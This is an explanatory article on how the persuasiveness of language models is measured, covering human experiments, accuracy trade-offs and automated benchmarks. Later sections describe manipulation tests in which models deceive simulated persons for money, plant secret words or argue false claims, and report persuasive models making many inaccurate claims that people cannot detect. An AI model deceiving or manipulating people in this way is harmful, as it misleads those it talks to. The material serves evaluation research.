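A longer reply can be more empathetic because it takes words to acknowledge a fear, paraphrase a problem and ask what worries someone most. A doctor who writes 17 words has no room to do all three, and the reader may reasonably conclude that the doctor was in a hurry. If longer replies score higher because they contain more acknowledgement, adjusting for length removes some of the empathy the researcher wanted to measure.

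Regression can't tell whether the extra words in a longer reply are acknowledgement or padding, because the numbers look the same in both cases. A researcher could test which one raters respond to by adding 30 words to each of two copies of Reply C, acknowledging the user's fear in one and describing how garlic grows in the other. If only the acknowledgement raises the empathy score, raters are responding to it. If both additions raise the score by about the same amount, raters are responding to length.

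Whether to adjust empathy scores for length also depends on the purpose of the comparison. A hospital choosing between a chatbot and its current replies needs the unadjusted difference, because patients will receive the replies at their actual lengths. To claim that one model's wording is more empathetic, a researcher needs the difference at equal length. Reporting both differences shows how much the result depends on length.

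Even sympathetic extra words take time to read. In the comparison by Burns and colleagues, Gemini's replies were the longest and the hardest to read, and their average reading-ease score corresponded to college-level text. A worried patient may give up halfway through an 889-word reply, whereas a rater in a study has agreed to read to the end.

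## Measuring persuasion by the change in people's views

Health campaigns often test advertisements by asking people how persuasive the advertisements seem, a rating researchers call perceived message effectiveness. It is quick to collect, but it measures people's impression of the message. To find out whether the message changes minds, researchers have to ask people for their views on the topic.

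### Perceived and actual persuasiveness

In 2018 the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe reviewed 151 comparisons between pairs of messages. In 58% of them, the message people rated as more persuasive also worked better, a rate not significantly better than chance. Across 35 studies, the average correlation between messages' ranks on perceived and actual effectiveness was −0.05.

Earlier evidence had looked much better. Dillard, Weber and Vail (2007), in *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, pooled 40 results and found a correlation of 0.41 between the ratings and people's attitudes. O'Keefe objects that such correlations compare people, whereas anyone choosing between messages needs to compare the messages. Suppose, for example, that three people read leaflet A, which urges them to take their blood pressure tablets, and three others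 read leaflet B. Everyone rates their leaflet's persuasiveness, and later their own willingness to take the tablets, out of 10.

| Reader | A: seems persuasive | A: willing afterwards | B: seems persuasive | B: willing afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keen | 9 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| Undecided | 6 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Reluctant | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| **Average** | **6** | **5** | **5** | **6** |

Across the six readers, the ratings of the leaflets and willingness to take the tablets correlate at 0.92. But leaflet A gets the higher rating while leaflet B leaves people more willing, so a campaign that relied on the ratings would print the less effective leaflet. O'Keefe suggests that the ratings may mostly measure how ready someone already is to change. On this explanation, a reader who is already keen to take the tablets finds any leaflet convincing and would have taken them anyway.

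Several researchers replied to the 2018 review, including Joseph Cappella, who defended the ratings as reliable, valid and efficient. Ma, Gottfredson and colleagues (2024) ran a randomised trial that followed people over time, reported in *Examining the longitudinal relationship between perceived and actual message effectiveness*. According to *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, which itself relies on persuasiveness ratings, vaping prevention adverts that seemed more persuasive at the start led to lower susceptibility to vaping much later. This answers O'Keefe if the better-rated adverts worked better than the others, but not if the people who gave high ratings were already less drawn to vaping. The result also may not apply to chatbots, because fluent writing could make a message seem persuasive whether or not it changes minds.

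### The standard experiment

An experiment that measures change usually has these steps.

1. Participants rate their agreement with a statement, often on several items from 0 to 100 that the researchers average.
2. A program randomly assigns each participant to a persuasive message, a persuasive conversation or a control group.
3. The control group reads or discusses nothing persuasive. In an active control, they chat with a model about an unrelated topic, so that both groups have had a conversation.
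4. Everyone rates the same statement again.
5. The researchers compare the groups, and may ask everyone again weeks or months later.

Suppose 1,000 people rate the statement "People with high blood pressure should keep taking their tablets even if they eat garlic." Half then talk to a model that argues for it, and the other half talk to a model about holidays.

| Group | Before | After | Change |
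|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive conversation | 60 | 72 | +12 |
| Holiday conversation | 60 | 62 | +2 |

The control group's views shifted by 2 points without any persuasion, perhaps because answering the question once made people think about it. The estimated effect is therefore 12 − 2 = 10 points.

Researchers can also express the effect as a share of the possible increase. Participants started at 60 and could rise by at most 40 points, so a 10-point effect is 25% of the possible increase. Suppose agreement with a second statement starts at 85, and the persuasive conversation raises it by 6 points more than the control does. This effect is smaller in raw points but is 40% of the possible increase. Both measures are correct, but they rank the two conversations in opposite orders, so researchers should state which one they use.

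Near the end of a scale, a small change can cover a large share of the remaining room. Someone who moves from 98 to 100 has covered all of it, while someone who moves from 40 to 70 has covered only half. It is therefore safer to calculate the share from group averages than to average individual shares. The human studies below report raw points, but one of the automated tests that Dementaviciute and colleagues compare divides the change by the room available.

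Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, but their first ratings can still differ slightly by chance. Researchers usually adjust for this with the same kind of regression that adjusts empathy scores for length, using the first rating in place of length. Suppose the persuasion group had started at 61 and finished at 73, while the control group had started at 59 and finished at 61. The groups would then differ by 2 points at the start and 12 at the end. If each extra point on the first rating goes with 0.8 more points on the second, the effect is 12 − 0.8 × 2 = 10.4 points. The slope, here 0.8, is usually below 1 because people who first give an unusually high or low rating tend to give a less extreme one the second time.

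The first rating also makes the estimate more precise. If first and second ratings correlate at 0.8, adjusting for the first removes 64% of the variation in the second. An experiment with 360 people would then be about as precise as one with 1,000 people and no first rating.

### What can distort the result

Asking the same question before and after a conversation gives participants a strong hint about the study's aim, and some may report the change they think the researchers want. Psychologists call this a demand effect. A control group that chats about an unrelated topic, such as holidays, doesn't remove it, because those participants can't tell which change the researchers want. A comparison between two persuaders arguing for the same view is less affected, since both groups of participants can guess the aim equally well.

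Researchers can leave out the first rating, but the measurement is then less precise. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, asked people for their opinion only after they had read a message. Other questions can also reveal a study's aim. *(Mis)representing the Opposition and Rhetorical Success* says that asking participants whether they noticed a misrepresentation may reveal the hypothesis or change how they read the message. Its researchers asked a separate group of 81 people that question before the main experiments.

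When most people already agree with a position, persuasion can't shift their views much further. The first part of *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) used issues with moderate public support for this reason. Starting opinion can also change a comparison between persuaders. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points among people who started a quarter of the way up the range of opinion and 3.7 points among those who started three-quarters of the way up. The lead may have been smaller in the second group because those people had less room to move.

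Dropout matters most when it differs between groups. If a model's pushy replies annoy people into leaving, only the more receptive ones remain to give a second rating. Researchers can correct for this cautiously by assuming that everyone who left kept their original opinion. If 90 of 100 people finish and move by 10 points on average, counting the other 10 as unmoved lowers the average to 9. In *Levers*, between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants dropped out after assignment, and this correction did not change the main results.

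In the 2026 study, between 3.5% and 5.0% of participants dropped out, and in two of the four experiments more people dropped out of the human conversations than the AI ones. The researchers used Lee bounds, which show how far selective dropout could have moved the result. Suppose 98% of people finish with the AI and 94% with a human. Removing the most persuaded 4% or so of the AI group gives a lower bound on AI's advantage. The study's lower bound was still above zero.

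### Model size and doing the task

*Measuring the persuasiveness of language models* (2024), by Durmus, Lovitt and colleagues at Anthropic, was an early study with human participants. Dementaviciute and colleagues list it among the studies in which models were at least as persuasive as humans. The next question was whether larger models would be even more persuasive.

*Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (2025) tested 720 messages written by 24 language models on 10 American political issues. The researchers randomly assigned 25,982 adults to read a message by a model, a message by a human, or no message. A message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.77 points. Each increase of 1 in the natural logarithm of a model's size added 1.26 points, so a tenfold increase in size added about 2.9 points, whether from 7 to 70 billion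 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) or from 70 to 700 billion. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, then among the most capable models, were not significantly more persuasive than a model with 7 billion parameters.

To find out why larger models were more persuasive, the researchers gave each message a task completion score of up to 3, based on whether it was legible, stayed on the issue and argued for the assigned side. They also measured its length, readability, and moral and emotional language. Only the task completion score reliably predicted persuasion. The fitted curve predicted no persuasion for models averaging 2 or less. When the researchers adjusted for task completion, the larger models' advantage shrank towards zero and was no longer statistically significant.

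Much of the apparent difference in persuasive skill may therefore have been a difference in following instructions, since a message about the wrong issue cannot change anyone's view on the assigned one. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, and larger models may have differed in ways that the other measures missed. Still, anyone comparing weak models with strong ones should first check whether the models completed the task. Because the best models already had perfect task completion scores, the researchers expected little further gain from size, at least for single messages.

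### What moved people in conversations

In *Levers*, 76,977 British adults talked to models about 707 political issues, in conversations that averaged seven turns and nine minutes. The conversations were more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) had found no evidence that interaction was much more persuasive than a single generic message. That study was smaller and could easily have missed a gap like the one in *Levers*, which was only about 3 points.

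Hackenburg and colleagues varied the models, their instructions and their training. They used GPT-4o to pick out the factual claims in the conversations and a version of it with web search to check them. On a sample of 198 messages, the correlation with professional fact-checkers was 0.87 for the number of claims and 0.84 for their accuracy scores. The table shows how each change affected persuasion and the percentage of claims that were accurate.

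| Change | Persuasion (points) | Accurate claims (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to give facts and evidence | +2.29 | −16 for the newer GPT-4o |
| Newer GPT-4o (March 2025) in place of the older (August 2024) | +3.50 | −12.5 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model (open models) | +2.32 | −2.2 |
| Training on successful conversations (open models) | +0.26, not significant | +4.9 |
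| Tailoring to the participant | +0.43 | not reported |
| Instructions to use invented information (one open model) | −0.73, not significant | −2.5 |

Larger models were more persuasive here too, by 1.59 points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. But two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by more than twice that, apparently because OpenAI trained them differently after the initial stage.

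Telling the model to use facts and evidence worked better than any of the alternative instructions. These included storytelling, appeals to the participant's moral values, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader first draws out the other person's views and listens. Deep canvassing and moral appeals did worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. Each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion, and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the explainable differences between all the conditions.

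However, participants were randomly assigned to the instructions given to the model, not to a number of claims. A model told to use evidence may also write longer replies or sound more authoritative. A cleaner test would compare replies of equal length that contain different numbers of claims.

The reward model in *Levers* was a version of GPT-4o trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the program sent the one predicted to change the person's opinion most. This raised the effect of a small Llama model (8 billion parameters) from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. Commercial models gained less, 0.63 points on average.

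In the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), Hackenburg says that very small models "can be fine-tuned" to be as persuasive as massive ones. In the preprint, though, further training on about 9,000 successful conversations barely made the small models more persuasive. The improvement came from a program that chose among replies, and that program was built on a large commercial model.

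### What happened to accuracy

Overall, 81% of the claims in *Levers* were accurate, but accuracy usually fell as persuasion rose. When the newer GPT-4o was told to give facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. For GPT-4.5, accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

The researchers also used a statistical model to identify the most persuasive combinations of language model, instructions and training. These combinations moved opinion by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition. They produced 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, while the average condition produced 5.6 claims, of which 16.0% were inaccurate. That is roughly six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one.

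The false claims may not be what persuaded people. Conditions with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. Telling a large Llama model to invent information didn't make it more persuasive either, but this is weak evidence because the instruction raised its share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. A model that produces many claims quickly may just get more of them wrong.

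The 2026 study found much the same. Across its conditions, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants also seemed largely unable to tell when claims were false. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up, and participants felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. Ratings of how informative a conversation was and measures of opinion change would therefore both miss the inaccuracy, so someone has to check the claims themselves.

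### AI against expert persuaders

In the 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with people who had a reason to be good at persuasion. Participants typed messages to a partner without being told whether it was a person or a model. The models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were instructed to persuade with information. The table shows how much each human group changed political opinions, compared with chatting to a model about a neutral topic.

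| Persuaders | Number | Preparation | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | None | 4.7 |
| Top laypeople from a persuasion tournament | 87 | 3 hours' practice | 7.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Topics 7 days ahead | 6.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8 hours' paid research and 1.5 hours' practice | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 |

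The models moved people by about 13 points, more than any human group did. The debaters had chosen the topics and could earn prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI, saw how far each of their earlier conversations had moved someone, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Their improvement after coaching was not statistically significant.

The AI's lead disappeared only when the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' message length and speed. The debaters had written about 54 words per message and taken 95 seconds, whereas the AI had written 294 words almost instantly. Under the limits, the AI made about 12 factual claims per conversation, down from about 37, and did no better than the coached debaters.

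The researchers attribute AI's advantage to the amount of information it supplies. Across 13 conditions, the logarithm of the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion. But the number of claims is probably not the whole explanation. Coaching led the debaters to make about 1.6 more claims per conversation, an increase of 54%, which implies that they made only four or five afterwards. The slowed AI made more than twice as many but was only as persuasive as they were. The debaters must have chosen their claims better or done something else well.

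Slowing the AI changed both the length of its replies and the delay before them, so the experiment can't show which mattered more. The chat program may also have favoured the AI, because it stopped the human persuaders from typing while they waited for a reply and stopped everyone from pasting text. Campaigners outside a laboratory can prepare paragraphs in advance.

Length may also affect empathy scores. When the AI's messages were short and slow, participants rated it 6.8 points lower out of 100 on how well it had understood them, and about 11.8 points lower on strength of argument. The extra text seems to have made people feel better understood as well as better informed, although the delay may have contributed to the difference.

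### Durability and behaviour

To see whether a change lasts, researchers have to question both groups again, because everyone's opinions drift. If the tablet group was at 66 three months later and the holiday group at 63, the remaining effect would be 3 points, or 30% of the original 10.

In *Levers*, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. In the 2026 study, 2,782 participants answered again in September 2026, between 5 and 10 months after their conversations. Among them, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. AI's effect was still 1.5 points larger than the human persuaders'.

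Hackenburg and colleagues argue that people who had only told the researchers what they wanted to hear would not still show an effect months later. This is a reasonable argument that the effect was not entirely a demand effect, but part of the original 12.9 points could still have been, since most of the effect disappeared.

Behaviour is harder to fake than an opinion, particularly when it costs money. In the fourth experiment of the 2026 study, Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 canvassers from a British fundraising firm asked people to donate to Save the Children, for which the firm had raised money for seven years. Each participant had a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it.

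People who had talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more on average than those who had chatted about a neutral topic, and people who had talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more. The AI increased both the number of people who gave something and the average gift. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another £1, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it participants donated.

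Giving away part of a bonus is real behaviour, but it is much easier than setting up a monthly payment from one's own account. Researchers also can't assume that whatever changes opinions will change behaviour. Hackenburg and colleagues cite their own earlier work, which found that AI's effects on attitudes could be unrelated to its effects on political actions such as signing petitions, and that conversations packed with information were less effective at producing action. They therefore told the model in the donation experiment to explain what an individual gift would achieve.

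### Pooling the studies

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 estimates from seven studies that compared models with human persuaders, with 17,422 participants in total. The pooled difference was close to zero, at 0.02 standard deviations in the models' favour (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09). But about 76% of the variation between the estimates reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance, so the average describes few of the studies well.

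The studies also measured different outcomes. Eight of the 12 estimates concern attitudes, such as support for a policy. One concerns intentions, and another measures how often people in a quiz followed the persuader's advice. The other two, both from a study of vaccination messages, are ratings of perceived effectiveness. When a study had several outcomes, Hölbling and colleagues chose the one closest to a real change in belief or behaviour, but the vaccination study had only the ratings.

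Dividing each difference by its standard deviation puts the results in the same units, but they still measure different things. If O'Keefe is right, a model could do better than its comparison on perceived effectiveness but worse on actual change, and pooling the two results would cancel them out.

Better evidence supports combining the other outcomes. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* compared results from 317 studies of 22 ways of varying a message, and found that the relative effectiveness of messages was very similar for attitudes, intentions and behaviour. This is reassuring for conventional messages, but AI's effects on attitudes were unrelated to its effects on political actions, which suggests that the same may not hold for conversations with a chatbot.

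Even two studies of attitudes can be hard to combine, because the standard deviation depends on the design. Suppose a model beats a human by 5 points and the final ratings have a standard deviation of 25. Dividing 5 by 25 gives a standardised difference of 0.20. If first and final ratings are equally spread out and correlate at 0.8, the changes in rating have a standard deviation of 15.8, and dividing the same 5 points by that gives 0.32, which is almost 60% larger.

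Hölbling and colleagues tried to explain the variation between studies. No factor was significant on its own, but model, subject, and format (a conversation or a single message) combined accounted for about 82% of the variation. In that analysis, conversations favoured the models more than single messages did. However, the regression estimated six numbers from 12 results, and the researchers warn that it may fit these studies too closely to predict others.

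Their search ended in May 2025, and the models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The 2026 study, in which AI clearly won, used newer models, longer conversations and the most effective instructions from *Levers*, so the pooled result doesn't contradict it.

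## Replacing people with models when scoring persuasion

Experiments on persuasion need thousands of paid participants, and researchers could not ethically test on them whether a model can persuade people to give up their savings. Automated tests avoid both problems by replacing the participants with software. *LLM Persuasiveness Evaluation* (2026), a review led by Dementaviciute, covers 30 such methods from 27 papers.

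### How automated tests produce a score

Some tests score only the text. The scorer may be an LLM judge that picks the more persuasive of two arguments, or a smaller model trained to do so on people's choices between pairs of texts. Other tests use a simulated persuadee, a language model that plays the person to be persuaded. The persuadee may rate its agreement with a claim before and after a conversation, as human participants do, or a program may check the transcript for an event, such as a payment.

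A program can also use a formal theory of argument to decide who won a debate, as on the platform described in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2026). The researchers ran 192 debates between people and models on a British political topic and collected 9,702 crowd judgements comparing the debaters. Models dominated the crowd's ranking but did much worse under the formal rules, where people remained competitive. A model's score can therefore depend heavily on the scoring method, and neither method measures whether anyone changed their mind.

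### Nine tests on the same fifteen models

Different studies usually test different models, which makes their methods hard to compare. In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute and colleagues adapted nine published methods to a shared setup and ran them on the same fifteen models, from the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1. GPT-4.1 mini played the persuadee wherever a method needed one, and GPT-4o was the judge. In three of the original methods, each model had tried to persuade a copy of itself, so a model that was hard to persuade would have seemed unpersuasive.

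| What the model has to do | What produces the score | Type of task |
|---|---|---|
| Persuade a simulated person to eat less meat | Persuadee's stated intentions after the first and last exchanges | Rational persuasion |
| Argue for an opinion on a social or political issue | Persuadee's agreement before and after | Rational persuasion |
| Justify choosing one argument over another | LLM judge compares the text with one by GPT-4 | Rational persuasion |
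| Talk a reluctant persuadee into a harmless request | LLM judge rates the attempt from 1 to 5 | Rational persuasion |
| Rewrite a text to make it more persuasive | Scorer trained on people's choices | Rational persuasion |
| Argue for a false factual claim | Persuadee's answer to a question | Manipulation |
| Get money out of the persuadee by deception | Amount the persuadee pays | Manipulation |
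| Make the persuadee say a secret word without noticing | Program finds the word, and a judge checks that the persuadee did not notice | Manipulation |
| Defend a wrong answer in a debate | Other debaters' answers before and after | Manipulation |

Some of these scores miss part of what the task seems to test. In the harmless-request test, the persuadee accepts or refuses, but its decision doesn't affect the score. The score is instead a judge model's rating of how effective the attempt was, so it measures perceived effectiveness. In the meat test, the persuadee answers the questionnaire for the first time after the opening exchange, so the score leaves out any effect of the persuader's first message.

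Seven different models came first on at least one of the nine tests. Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two and last on another.

### Rank correlation

The tests use units as different as dollars and win rates, so Dementaviciute and colleagues compare how they rank the models. Spearman's rank correlation, $\rho$, is 1 if two tests put the models in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other. Without ties, the formula is

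$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of models and $d$ is the difference between a model's ranks on the two tests. Here is an invented example with five models.

| Model | Rank on opinion test | Rank on payment test | $d^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 14, so $\rho$ is 1 − 84/120, or 0.30. A developer looking for the least persuasive model would choose E after the opinion test and C after the payment test.

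The real tests agreed slightly less than this. Across the eight that were reliable enough to compare, the average pairwise correlation was 0.25, and no pair exceeded 0.73. A single correlation across fifteen models is imprecise, with a standard error of about 0.27 when the true value is near zero. Averaging over 28 pairs reduces this error, but only to a limited extent because every pair uses the same fifteen models. An interval that accounts for the choice of models runs from 0.00 to 0.50, so the tests may agree moderately or not at all, but they are unlikely to agree closely.

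### Why noise does not explain the disagreement

Two tests that measure the same trait can rank models differently if both are noisy. Split-half reliability measures the noise within one test. Researchers randomly divide the items into two halves, score every model on each half, and correlate the two sets of scores. Half a test is noisier than a whole one, so they estimate the full test's reliability with the Spearman-Brown formula, $2r/(1+r)$, where $r$ is the correlation between the halves. If the halves correlate at 0.80, the full test's reliability is 1.6/1.8, or 0.89.

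Dementaviciute and colleagues used 100 random splits for each test. Eight tests had reliabilities between 0.82 and 0.99. To estimate how closely two tests would agree without noise, they divided the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

$$\rho_{\text{corrected}}=\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{r_a r_b}}$$

The two least reliable of the eight tests were the meat test, at 0.82, and the harmless-request test, at 0.90. The square root of 0.82 × 0.90 is 0.86, so if these two correlated at 0.25, the correlation corrected for noise would be 0.25/0.86, or 0.29. Researchers often expect two measures of the same quality to correlate at 0.7 or more. For noise to reduce a true correlation of 0.7 to 0.25, both tests would need reliabilities of about 0.36, far below any of the eight.

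The researchers used the lower end of each reliability's confidence interval to make the correction as large as was plausible, but the average correlation rose only from 0.25 to 0.29. They also ran a fifth of the items twice. For the least repeatable of the eight tests, scores from the two runs correlated at 0.64. If every test were that unreliable, the correction would still raise the average only to 0.39.

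Scores can be highly reliable and still consistently favor long texts. Dementaviciute and colleagues checked for this bias in the rewriting test because length partly predicts the human choices used to train its scorer. After they removed the effect of length, the new ranking correlated at 0.93 with the old one, so length mattered little in that test. They did not run the same check on the other tests.

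The debate test's reliability was only 0.74, apparently because the researchers had limited each message to 512 tokens, or a few hundred words. Without the limit, reliability rose to 0.93, but the new ranking correlated at only 0.21 with the old one. Changing a setting that few readers would notice therefore altered the ranking about as much as switching to a different test would.

### Ability and willingness

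Dementaviciute and colleagues count a refused attempt as zero in their main results, so a model that refuses to deceive a persuadee gets the same score as one that tries and fails. Claude Fable 5.1 refused every secret-word game, and both it and GPT-OSS-120B almost always refused to try to get money. When the researchers excluded refused and empty attempts, the average correlation between tests rose from 0.25 to 0.34. Direct refusals therefore explain some of the disagreement between tests, but most of it remains.

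Models can also decline without saying so. In the false-claim test, a model has to write a paragraph supporting a wrong answer to a factual question, and the persuadee reads it before answering the question. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never refused openly, but it corrected the false claim in 64% of its paragraphs. Models declined, openly or not, in between 12% (EXAONE 4.0.1) and 84% (Claude Fable 5.1) of their paragraphs. Those that declined more often tended to score lower (rank correlation −0.81).

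The score is roughly the share of paragraphs in which the model argues as asked, multiplied by its success rate when it does. GPT-5.6 Sol argued for the false claim in about 36% of paragraphs and succeeded in 91% of those, for an overall score of about 33%. A model that argued in 88% of paragraphs with the median success rate of 63% would score about 55%. It would look much more persuasive than GPT-5.6 Sol, even though it would succeed less often when it argued.

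When Dementaviciute and colleagues scored only the paragraphs that supported the claim, the test's average correlation with the other reliable tests rose from −0.26 to 0.38. But these paragraphs aren't a random sample. A model that declines most claims may still argue for the more plausible ones, which would raise its success rate. GPT-4.1 mini both sorted the paragraphs and played the persuadee, so it may have classed some weak arguments as refusals.

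A low manipulation score may therefore reflect good safeguards rather than a lack of skill, and a skilled model could still manipulate people if someone got around the safeguards. Developers can measure skill more directly by testing a model before its final safety training, as OpenAI does with the payment and secret-word tests, but outside researchers usually have only the released version.

Refusing one task doesn't show that a model is generally unwilling to manipulate. Dementaviciute and colleagues cite a study by Zaman and colleagues that ranked six models by how often they manipulated in each of six settings. The rankings had an average correlation of only 0.055. The LLM Persuasion Safety Hub's *Resources* page lists another benchmark, APE, which measures whether models attempt persuasion on harmful topics. According to Dementaviciute and colleagues, its developers found that models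 often do, even on topics they would refuse to help with directly.

### General capability

Dementaviciute and colleagues also tested the fifteen models on knowledge and reasoning and on following instructions, then averaged the results into a capability score. Scores on the political-opinion test had a correlation of 0.90 with capability, the highest of any persuasion test. Scores on the payment test had almost no relationship with capability (−0.04). Scores on the false-claim test were negatively correlated with capability (−0.57), because the more capable models refused more often.

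Two tests may therefore agree only because both favour capable models. A partial correlation estimates how far they agree once capability is taken out:

$$\rho_{ab\cdot C}=\frac{\rho_{ab}-\rho_{aC}\,\rho_{bC}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{aC}^2)(1-\rho_{bC}^2)}}$$

Here $\rho_{ab}$ is the correlation between tests $a$ and $b$, and $\rho_{aC}$ and $\rho_{bC}$ are their correlations with capability. The opinion and meat tests correlated at 0.56 with each other, and at 0.90 and 0.63 with capability. Since 0.90 × 0.63 is 0.57, capability accounts for all of their agreement, and the partial correlation is about zero. The false-claim and meat tests had a raw correlation of −0.11, but capability correlated negatively with the first and positively with the second, and the partial correlation is 0.39.

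Across the eight tests, adjusting for capability lowered the average correlation from 0.25 to 0.15. This adjustment may also remove part of what makes a model persuasive, since making a good argument takes knowledge and reasoning. Adjusting for length can similarly remove some of the empathy from a reply's score. But if a new model scores higher on persuasion, a reader needs its capability score to see whether it has become especially persuasive or just better at most things.

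### Disagreement about the most capable models

Most of the agreement between the tests comes from the ten smaller or older models. The average correlation between tests was 0.35 among these ten, which the researchers ran on their own machines, and 0.00 among the five frontier models, which they accessed through the developers' services. Most tests ranked the smallest models near the bottom, but the order at the top varied from test to test. Claude Fable 5.1 was in the top two on four of the five rational persuasion tests and in the bottom two on all three reliable manipulation tests.

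The interval around the figure for the frontier models, −0.16 to 0.19, mainly reflects which items the tests used. Five other frontier models might give a different result, since a single correlation across five models has a standard error of about 0.5. The five are also closer in capability than the whole set, which makes them harder to rank. Still, these are the models that most concern regulators, and their ranking on one test did not predict their ranking on another.

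Claude Fable 5.1's results suggest that rational persuasion and manipulation tests measure different things, but eight tests are too few to confirm it. The five rational persuasion tests correlated at 0.56 with each other on average. The three reliable manipulation tests correlated at only 0.03 with each other and 0.06 with the rational ones. The researchers tried eighteen ways of grouping the tests, including by topic, by length of conversation and by what produced the score. Even if no grouping mattered, eighteen independent comparisons would have about a 60% chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05. The groupings overlap, so the true chance is lower, and the researchers used a correction that allows for this. It raised the p-value for rational persuasion against manipulation from 0.036 to 0.39, and no other grouping was significant after correction. The division is still plausible,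 especially given the refusals.

### Checks against human judgements

Researchers have compared only some automated methods with people. In their review, Dementaviciute and colleagues report that agreement with people is strong for methods that score arguments but mixed for methods that measure changes in belief or behaviour. An earlier study, *Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?* (2024), also found that models could tell strong arguments from weak ones about as well as people.

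Three tests in the nine-method comparison use an LLM judge, but only the one on justifying a choice of argument had published human verdicts to compare with the judge's. GPT-4o agreed with 77% of the 211 usable verdicts (kappa 0.62). This is good agreement, but the human verdicts were themselves impressions of persuasiveness, so O'Keefe's objection to such ratings also applies to the judge.

### How simulated persuadees differ from people

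Researchers can test a model that stands in for the person being persuaded by giving it arguments that have already changed, or failed to change, a real person's mind. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) took such arguments from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to challenge it and mark any reply that changes their view. They formed 3,016 pairs, each with one successful and one unsuccessful reply to the same post. They then had eight models play the person who wrote the post, read one reply at a time and report whether it had changed their view.

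The models were wrong about 41% to 46% of the time, when guessing would have been wrong 50% of the time. Kappa was between 0.08 and 0.18. They also erred in different directions, with GLM-4.7 accepting about a third of the replies and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite about 80%. When the researchers asked Gemini whether the reply would change the poster's view, instead of asking it to play the poster, it accepted only about 20%. The arguments were the same, so a researcher could make Gemini look easy or hard to persuade just by rewording the instructions.

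People and models also responded to different kinds of argument. Replies that relied only on emotion changed people's minds 42% of the time, but the models accepted only 24% of them on average. This comparison is uncertain because only about 1% of replies were of this kind. Replies that combined reasoning, emotion and signs of credibility, such as expertise or personal experience, provide more evidence because they made up 15% of the total. They persuaded people 57% of the time and models 66% of the time. Chen and colleagues conclude that models give less weight than people to emotional appeals and more to credibility signals. People were also more easily persuaded by replies that brought in new content, whereas models more often accepted replies that stayed close to the wording of the original post.

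Such differences could distort a ranking of models. A model that persuades people with a moving story might score poorly with a simulated persuadee, while one that keeps citing its sources might score higher than it would with people.

The low agreement isn't entirely due to the models. They had no information about the posters beyond the posts, and another person might also struggle to guess what would change a stranger's mind. The forum's labels are also imperfect, because some people change their minds only after further discussion or never acknowledge it. In *A Hybrid Theory and Data-driven Approach to Persuasion Detection*, Hoang, Ransom and colleagues (2025) gave models the easier task of picking the successful reply from a pair. Three models were right 57% to 65% of the time. The researchers also had models rate the replies on qualities such as how interesting they were, and a separate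 program trained on those ratings was right up to 83% of the time. The replies therefore seem to contain useful evidence that the models did not use when asked directly, at least on this forum.

A simulation can also get the average change about right while ranking arguments badly. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) compared six models with 391 people in the UK who had given their views on three topics before and after reading Reddit comments. The researchers gave each model a participant's real starting view and a persona based on that person's demographics and personality. With this information, five of the six models showed no overall bias towards one side. But in all six, the simulated views changed more often than people's did, and by smaller amounts. All six also failed to rank the comments by how convincing they were, which a persuasion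 test depends on. The models did worse still when they had to generate the starting views themselves, as models simulating people often do.

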